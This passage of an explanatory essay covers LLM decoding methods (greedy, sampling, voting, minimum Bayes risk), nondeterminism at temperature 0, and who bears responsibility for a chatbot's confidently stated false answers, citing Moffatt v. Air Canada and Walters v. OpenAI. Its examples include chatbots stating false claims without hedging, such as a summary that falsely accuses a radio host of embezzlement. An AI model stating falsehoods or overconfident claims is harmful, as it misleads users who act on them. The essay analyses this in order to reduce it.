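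Greedy decoding picks "John" because 0.55 is more than 0.45, and it can't go back when the surname turns out to be uncertain. The full name it gives has a probability of 0.275. If the probabilities are calibrated, greedy decoding is right 27.5% of the time on such questions, while the most probable full name is right 45% of the time. Sampling also does better than greedy decoding here, and is right about 35% of the time ($0.45^2 + 0.275^2 + 0.275^2$).

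An older method called beam search keeps several partial replies and compares their total probabilities, so it would find Mary Smith. But it looks for the most probable string of words, which may not express the most probable meaning. Suppose a model splits its 0.70 for G12C across five wordings, at 0.14 each, and has one wording for G12D, at 0.20. The most probable sentence is then the one for G12D. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that maximising the probability of a text is the wrong objective because it treats paraphrases and contradictions of that text as equally wrong.

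### Choosing among whole answers

The simplest way to find the leading answer is to sample several complete replies and return the most common one. Researchers call this self-consistency when the model reasons before each answer. The table shows how it works for the sotorasib model, with ties broken at random and probabilities again assumed to be calibrated.

| Samples per question | How often the vote returns G12C | How often the result is right |
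|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 54% |
| 3 | 81% | 60% |
| 10 | 96% | 68% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 70% |

Drawing ten samples means generating ten times as much text, which takes a lot of computation if each reply includes long reasoning. The system also needs to tell when two replies give the same answer. That is easy for numbers, but free-text replies have to be clustered by meaning, as in semantic entropy.

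In *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025), voting on GSM8K maths problems raised accuracy from 41.4% to 46.8% in one setting and from 74.4% to 77.0% in another. Voting may help less with factual recall, because it can only return an answer that the model has sampled. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three open models. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. On 9%, the model never sampled the correct answer, but a classifier that read the model's activations scored it above every sampled one. Using the classifier to choose among the samples gave 12% higher accuracy, in relative terms, than taking the greedy answer.

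Minimum Bayes risk decoding extends voting to cases where some errors are worse than others. It gives each candidate answer $a$ an expected cost, or risk, using a function $d(a, b)$ for how bad it is to say $a$ if the answer is $b$:

$$R(a) = \sum_b P(b \mid x)\, d(a, b)$$

It then returns the candidate with the lowest risk. If the loss is 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $R(a)$ is $1 - P(a \mid x)$, and the method returns the most probable answer. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) therefore treats self-consistency as a special case of this method. For the sotorasib model, the returned answer still has a risk of 0.30.

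Depending on how error is measured, minimum Bayes risk decoding can return an answer that is not the most probable one. Suppose a model dates a building to 1912 with probability 0.40, to 1950 with 0.30 and to 1951 with 0.30. A vote returns 1912. If error is the number of years by which a date is wrong, the expected error is 23.1 years for 1912 and 15.5 years for 1950, so minimum Bayes risk decoding returns 1950.

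The exact calculation is impossible because it would have to cover every possible text, so systems use samples. Choosing the best of ten samples requires comparing up to 45 pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of samples. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, avoid most of these comparisons by first converting each reply into a simpler form, such as a label or a set of names. For sets, one of their rules keeps every item that appears in at least half of the samples. If three samples name inventors A and B, B and C, and A and C, the result names all three, though no single sample did. Their method outperformed beam search and self-consistency on question answering, summarising and translation.

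A system can also abstain when its samples disagree too much. Suppose it answers only if at least eight of ten samples agree. The sotorasib model's leading answer, G12C, has a probability of only 0.70, so the system should decline. But in about 38% of attempts, eight or more samples will be G12C and the system will answer. Whether the user gets an answer therefore depends on chance, though any answer given will almost always be G12C.

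Disagreement among sampled answers also isn't always the best sign of a false answer. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested semantic entropy and another sampling method on four models and five languages, and found that classifiers trained on the models' activations did better. Pawar and colleagues tried five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2 and found that higher ones generally produced more disagreement but didn't consistently improve detection of false answers.

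### Accuracy at different temperatures

The gap between 70% and 54% applies to questions with the sotorasib split. Recent studies mostly find small differences in accuracy between temperature 0 and temperature 1 across a whole test. In *MemoReason* (2026), OLMo-3 7B answered 69.67% of questions about real facts correctly at temperature 0 and 69.42% at 0.5.

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 open models on questions about supplied documents at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. With the shortest documents, the median difference between the best and worst temperature was about 2 points. For questions about things the documents didn't contain, the models made up fewer answers at a higher temperature in 53% of the combinations. Roig works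 for the AI company Kamiwaza, but the study includes models from many developers.

Simhi and colleagues' trivia tests suggest that most questions don't have a close split, so the differences are probably small. If one question in ten had the sotorasib split and the model never varied on the rest, always giving the most probable answer would raise accuracy by only 1.6 points.

Accuracy can fall steeply above temperature 1. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that the base version of Llama 3 8B got 59.2% of TriviaQA questions right at temperature 0.1 and 33.6% at temperature 2. Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, found that some small models lost more than 60% of their accuracy as the temperature rose to 2. But they tested only questions that each model had answered correctly at temperature 0, so accuracy could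 only fall. The loss would have been smaller if they had included questions that a model gets wrong at temperature 0 but sometimes gets right when sampling.

Unlucky draws between plausible answers may explain little of this decline, at least on reasoning tasks. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open models on MMLU-Pro. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points and the others lost at most 10. At 1.3, those six more often reached the length limit or never stated an answer, but they didn't give more wrong answers. Most of the loss occurred above the typical default temperatures of 0.6 to 1. La Rosa used only 50 questions per test, so the size of each drop is uncertain.

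Developers keep random sampling partly for variety, since someone who asks for a story twice usually wants a different one each time. Sampling also helps models avoid endless repetition. Roig found that some models fell into it up to 48 times as often at temperature 0 as at temperature 1, mainly with long documents. In reasoning tasks, sampling lets a model try several approaches. Voting depends on this variety, because ten greedy replies would be nearly identical. When *Sample Smart, Not Hard* lowered the temperature to 0.6, single answers became more accurate but voting helped less, probably because the samples were less diverse.

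### Why answers can differ at temperature 0

Greedy decoding should give the same reply to the same prompt every time, but in practice it often doesn't. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

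The differences start with rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting first gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different logits depending on how busy the server is. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which batch their request joins.

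Such small differences change a greedy reply only when two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. Rounding could reverse their order, and everything after that word may then differ. Rounding is very unlikely to reverse the order of G12C at 0.70 and G12D at 0.20, but it could easily decide between John Brown and John Clark, whose surnames are equally probable.

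Rounding also affects the probabilities themselves. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8 vary noticeably between runs, while those near 0 or 1 hardly vary at all. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) repeatedly sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the same one-letter prompt over two weeks and got fluctuating log-probabilities. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) warns that such variation can be large enough to invalidate benchmark results that ignore it.

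Engineers can remove the variation by making the order of additions independent of the batch. With this change, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's replies were identical, but a speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a later version.

The variation at temperature 0 doesn't measure the model's uncertainty. The 992 to 8 split depends on the server's load and on rounding, so it doesn't mean that the model gave "Queens" a probability of 0.992. If this explanation is right, the model gave the two options about equal probabilities.

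### What a fixed answer hides

The main objection to always giving the most probable answer is that the model still overstates its confidence, and the overstatement is harder to detect because asking again produces the same answer. Suppose a model's calibrated probabilities for three answers are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Always giving the most probable answer makes it right 40% of the time, compared with about 35% under random sampling. But it now gives everyone who asks an answer with a 60% chance of being wrong, without qualification.

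If the model sampled, two people who asked the same question would get different answers about 65% of the time, and anyone who compared the answers would see that something was wrong. If it always gives its most probable answer, both people get the same one, and a careful user who asks again may take the repetition as confirmation. Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that a language model represents a distribution over replies, and that reducing it to one reply per prompt conceals the model's uncertainty and hides rare but dangerous outputs from anyone testing it.

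Some questions have more than one documented answer. For instance, sources disagree on whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,094 such questions and tested 32 models on them. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both accounts on 52.4% of the questions and only one on nearly all the others. A system that always gave the same one-sided reply to a question would leave out the same account every time.

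The objection is weaker for users who ask only once, because they never see the answers vary. For them, sampling only raises the chance of reading a false answer. Relying on sampling to reveal uncertainty means giving many people worse answers so that a few can notice that the answers differ.

A fixed answer does not always report the model's best guess. Voting with enough samples does, but greedy decoding can miss it, as when it chose a John at 0.275 over Mary Smith at 0.45. The best guess can also change with the wording of the question, as it did for the model that named two different national animals for Greenland. It also depends on how errors are judged, since 1912 was the best guess if only the exact year counted and 1950 if being close mattered.

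Always giving the most probable answer would stop chance from picking the answer, but it would not fix wording that claims too much. Even if an answer really is the model's best guess, it is misleading when the reply doesn't present it as a guess.

Voting has an advantage over greedy decoding because it also measures uncertainty. If seven of ten samples give G12C, the system can use that count to hedge its reply, with the wording methods described earlier, or to abstain. Tomov and colleagues show that a high remaining risk is a real warning, because the model's risk for the true answer must be at least as high. A low remaining risk is less reassuring. The model trained on bad sources has a remaining risk of 0.30, the same as the usual sotorasib model, but its risk for the true answer is 0.80.

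## Who is responsible for a confident claim produced by chance?

Nobody picks the sentence "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D" when a decoder draws it, but people trained the model, set the odds of the draw and decided to show each user a single reply. The developer, the company that trained the model, made most of these choices, and developers have recently taken over some that their customers used to make. The developer therefore seems to bear most of the responsibility for the confident wording and much of the responsibility for how often unlucky draws occur. A company that puts a chatbot on its own website is also responsible for what the chatbot tells customers there.

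### Who controls what

| Party | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Developer | Training, including how readily the model hedges; the default sampling settings; whether customers may change them or see token probabilities |
| Deployer (a company that builds the model into its own product) | Instructions to the model; sampling settings, where the developer allows it; the number of samples behind each reply; any check before the user sees it |
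| User | The wording of the question; whether to ask again; whether to check the answer before acting on it |

Deployers can set the temperature on many older models, but the leading developers have mostly removed this setting from their newer ones. The table below summarises the rules in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* and Moonshot AI's developer documentation.

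| Model | What happens when a customer sets its own temperature |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | Not supported, so the customer must remove the setting |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | Not supported unless the customer turns reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | The request fails |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | The setting works |
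| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | The system ignores the setting |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning on | The system ignores the setting |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | The request fails unless the temperature is 1.0 |

If a request to set the temperature fails, the deployer at least learns that it can't control the random sampling. If a hospital set the temperature to 0 on Gemini 3.6 Flash, it would get no error and might wrongly believe that it had turned random sampling off.

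OpenAI tells customers to stop requesting token probabilities when reasoning is on. On GPT-6 Astra, reasoning is always on, so a deployer can't see whether an answer had a probability of 0.70 or 0.20.

Deployers have also lost a way to control the wording. Some used prefilling, as Lindsey did in his experiment, to make an answer begin with "Probably". Anthropic no longer supports prefilling on Claude Fable 5, and Google rejects prefilled requests on Gemini 3.6 Flash.

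A small change to a default can affect many answers. Anthropic's *Release Notes* report that in 2025 the company lowered the default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all its models. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.995 and a wrong one 0.005. A top-p of 0.999 keeps both answers, while 0.99 keeps only the right one. Over a million such replies, the change would prevent about 5,000 false statements without deployers having to do anything. It would not help in the sotorasib example, where all three answers are needed to reach 0.99.

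A deployer can still lower the chance of returning an unlucky draw, even if it sees only the text of the model's replies. It can take several samples and return the most common answer, or decline to answer when they disagree. But it has to pay for the extra samples, and it can't change how the model was trained.

### No one chose the sentence

The argument that nobody is responsible starts from how little anyone knew. The engineers who trained the model didn't know that someone would ask about sotorasib, the deployer never saw the reply, and the user only asked a question. With a different random number, the user would have read the correct answer, G12C, even though everyone had acted the same way. It therefore seems unfair to blame someone for the false reply when nobody would be blamed for the true one.

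The random number used to choose a model's words may not be truly random. Anthropic is adding a watermark to the text of new Claude models to comply with the EU AI Act. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), a secret key and the few preceding words now settle choices that an arbitrary random number used to settle. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of a die. It also says the watermark doesn't change who is legally responsible for an output. That seems right, because neither the key nor the random number was aimed at a particular answer. The excuse that a false sentence came about by chance therefore depends on nobody having aimed at that sentence, not on true randomness.

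Anthropic describes the choices the watermark uses as low-stakes, such as whether to call the weather "overcast" or "grey". It says the watermark has nothing to act on where only one word is right, as in the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*. This is true if the model gives that word nearly all the probability. If it gives three words probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the decoder can pick any of them, and the probabilities don't show whether the words are synonyms or whether some would make the statement false.

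The best reply to the argument is that someone chose a process with a knowable error rate. Suppose a chatbot gives a million replies a day and 2% of them, on average, state a false minority answer, which makes 20,000 false statements a day. If the draws are independent, the total will fall between about 19,700 and 20,300 on 95% of days. The company can therefore predict the total to within 2%, even though it can't predict the individual sentences.

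The company could also reduce the total number of false statements. If all 20,000 come from questions with the same split as the sotorasib question, and the model's most probable answer is true each time, returning the most common of three samples would cut the number to about 12,500, and ten samples would cut it to about 2,600. A company that decides against ten samples because of the cost has in effect accepted about 17,400 extra false statements a day. This may be reasonable for recipes, but it is much harder to defend for cancer drugs.

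A known error rate is not enough to show fault. Pharmacists also make mistakes at a fairly predictable rate. We ask whether the pharmacy took reasonable care to keep that rate down, and we normally still hold it responsible for each wrong prescription. The same two standards could apply to a chatbot's errors.

The rate argument is also weaker for any one false answer than for the total. Suppose a model gives a particular false answer to a common question with probability 0.002. A developer that ran the question 100 times would have only an 18% chance of seeing that answer, but if a million people asked, about 2,000 would get it. The developer could fairly say it didn't know about this error, though it would have known to expect errors like it.

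A user who acted on G12D would find it hard to prove whether the error came from an unlucky draw or from bad sources the model had learned from, because the wording is the same in both cases. If the draw was unlucky, a different decoding method would probably have given her the right answer, so the choice of method caused the mistake. The method made little difference if the model had learned the error. She could ask again many times, but the company might have changed the model since, and on GPT-6 Astra even the deployer can't get the token probabilities. Only the developer could easily find out, which is a good reason to put the burden of explanation on it.

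### The tone and the fact

It is much more accurate to say that no one chose the letter D than to say that no one chose to leave out "probably". In the earlier example of a thousand replies, 980 had no hedge, so training had made it nearly certain that anyone who got G12D would see it stated as fact. Developers decide how to train a model and what to reward, and they can measure how often it hedges. They are therefore responsible for the confident tone, even if they aren't responsible for the letter.

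If the tone is the fault, however, the developer made the same mistake in the 686 unhedged replies that correctly named G12C. Philosophers call cases like this moral luck. In Thomas Nagel's example, a negligent lorry driver gets far more blame if a child happens to run into the road, though his driving is no worse. Someone who thinks luck shouldn't affect blame will say the developer is equally at fault for all 980 unhedged replies, while someone who thinks outcomes matter will say it owes more to the 294 people who read something false.

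Responsibility for an error can be separated from responsibility for stating it confidently, but the harm usually depends on both the error and the confidence. A user who reads "It might be G12D" has a reason to check before acting. If a model learned the error from bad sources but was unsure of it, a hedge would also warn its users, whereas better decoding would not help them.

Deployers and users share some responsibility for a claim's confident tone. OpenAI suggests instructions that deployers can copy into their prompts. One, intended to reduce jargon and stock phrases, tells the model to avoid "vague qualifiers". Another, intended to get it to finish tasks without stopping for approval, tells it not to add "unsolicited warnings, disclaimers". Neither was written for questions about medicines, but if a drug-information service copied them, the model might drop a "probably" it would otherwise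 have included. OpenAI would have written the instructions, but the deployer would have chosen to use them for a purpose they weren't meant for. A user who asks for a one-word answer also leaves no room for a hedge.

### Speaking on someone's behalf

People often speak through others, or through machines, and remain responsible for what is said. A press officer, for example, can commit a company to a claim its directors had not heard. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, applies this idea to programs that generate text. He argues that such systems can author original messages and can even simulate the force of a speech act, such as an assertion, which leaves open who, if anyone, is responsible for what they produce. He proposes treating their output as proxy speech, for which law or convention assigns responsibility to someone other than the system.

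On this view, the rules settle who is responsible, so it doesn't matter much whether the asserter is the conversation, the persona or nothing at all. It also doesn't matter that D was improbable, since a company can accept responsibility for its chatbot's improbable replies as easily as for its probable ones.

*What Might Machines Mean?* makes a similar proposal. It starts from three familiar ways to perform a speech act indirectly: through a recording, through a proxy and on a condition. It then argues that artificial speakers characteristically act as proxies for the people who create them, and that some of these speakers meet the mental conditions for doing so.

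A proxy, such as a press officer, is the best match for a chatbot, because a press officer also chooses words that the company has not seen. A recording is a poor match, because whoever records a message knows what it says. A conditional speech act comes closer than a recording. For example, a pharmacy that sets up a text message reading "Your prescription is ready" has committed itself to that claim whenever its system sends the message, even if a software fault sends it too early. But the pharmacy wrote that message, while no one wrote the chatbot's claim "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D".

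A press officer speaks for a company only on matters that the company has authorised. Proxy speech therefore describes an airline's chatbot well when it answers questions about the airline's fares, since the airline has a position on its fares and has put the chatbot there to state it. It describes a general chatbot discussing cancer drugs less well. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably have no official view on what sotorasib targets, and they warn users that their chatbots make mistakes. One could say that they have authorised their chatbots to answer almost any question. In that case, if a chatbot tells one user that sotorasib targets G12C and another that it targets G12D, the company has made both statements and should answer for both, as it would if two press officers contradicted each other.

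In *AI Assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) also discuss AI systems that generate assertions on behalf of people. They doubt that losing credibility could harm a chatbot, but this matters less in such cases because the company behind the chatbot can lose customers, money and reputation.

A company might try to avoid responsibility for a chatbot's claim by saying that the machine made it and that the machine can't be blamed. Treating the chatbot's output as proxy speech rules this out, because a proxy speaks on someone else's behalf. Air Canada tried a similar argument before a tribunal.

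### What courts have decided

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its chatbot's false statement. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on the airline's website told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had failed in its duty to take reasonable care that its information was accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

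Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, an argument it called a "remarkable submission". It saw no difference between a false statement from the chatbot and one on an ordinary page of the website. It also rejected the idea that Moffatt should have checked the policy page, since he had no reason to think one part of the website was more reliable than another.

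Randomness played no part in the tribunal's decision. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, so we can't tell from the ruling whether it was a language model or whether another customer would have got the same answer. Neither question seems to matter under the tribunal's reasoning, which was that the airline gave the customer false information and hadn't taken enough care to prevent it.

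*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) had the opposite outcome. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, gave ChatGPT a link to a legal complaint and asked for a summary. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open links. When he tried again, it produced a summary that falsely accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued for defamation, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

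The court gave several independent reasons. Riehl could not reasonably have taken the reply as fact, because ChatGPT had displayed warnings to him about its limits and OpenAI's terms warned of errors. He also had the complaint itself and soon established that the summary was false. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or that he had suffered damage. The court rejected the argument that releasing a model known to make mistakes is negligent in itself, because that would be strict liability (liability without fault).

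That last point is the strongest legal objection to the argument from a foreseeable error rate. But it applies only to the simplest version, in which the existence of errors proves fault. A plaintiff could still argue that a company was negligent because it knew its error rate and declined a cheap way to reduce it. Walters lost partly because he offered no adequate evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. Evidence that a few extra samples would have exposed the error might meet that requirement.

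This court also didn't consider how likely the accusation had been, though ChatGPT's two different replies to the same link suggest that chance affected what Riehl read. A low probability would have supported OpenAI's claim that it took reasonable care, but Walters could have cited it as evidence that OpenAI could have filtered out the accusation by sampling again.

The two results are consistent because both depended on what the reader could reasonably believe and how careful the company had been. An airline is expected to know its own fares, and Moffatt lost money by relying on what he read, whereas Riehl didn't believe the summary.

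Sampling may matter more when a court orders a company to stop repeating a claim. In September 2025, the Regional Court of Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against the AI company xAI, whose chatbot Grok had falsely stated on the social network X that tax money funded the campaign group Campact. Retraining the model alone might cut the claim's probability to 0.001, but the model would still make the claim in about one relevant reply in a thousand. To comply reliably, the company would probably need a filter that checks replies before posting them.

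### What developers have promised

The two largest developers have published standards for how confident their models should sound, and the unhedged G12D reply violates both. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, rank five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

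The ranking doesn't determine when to hedge, because it gives only the order of the outcomes, not how much worse each is than the last. Suppose the outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the model's leading answer, G12C, has a 70% chance of being right. The second column of the table uses these values, and the third gives a confident wrong answer a much lower score.

| Reply | Expected points if a confident error is worth 0 | Expected points if a confident error is worth −4 |
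|---|---|---|
| "It's G12C" | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| "It's probably G12C" | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| "I don't know" | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With evenly spaced values, hedging is never the best choice. A model should answer flatly when its chance of being right is above 50% and decline when it is below. Only a heavier penalty for confident errors makes "probably" the best reply at 70%. A developer that wants its model to hedge must therefore decide how heavily to penalize those errors, and this decision affects every user.

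Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses the problem more directly. It asks Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and not to convey a belief with more or less confidence than it has. If the sotorasib model has a credence of 0.70 in G12C, the flat G12D reply breaks both rules, and the flat G12C reply still breaks the second, even though it is true and is the model's best guess.

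Such rules apply to the model, but the network doesn't control the random draw. The model can hedge before the letter or correct itself afterwards, if its training has taught it to. So a developer that publishes these standards has to meet part of them itself, by training the model to hedge or by changing how its systems choose among the model's answers.
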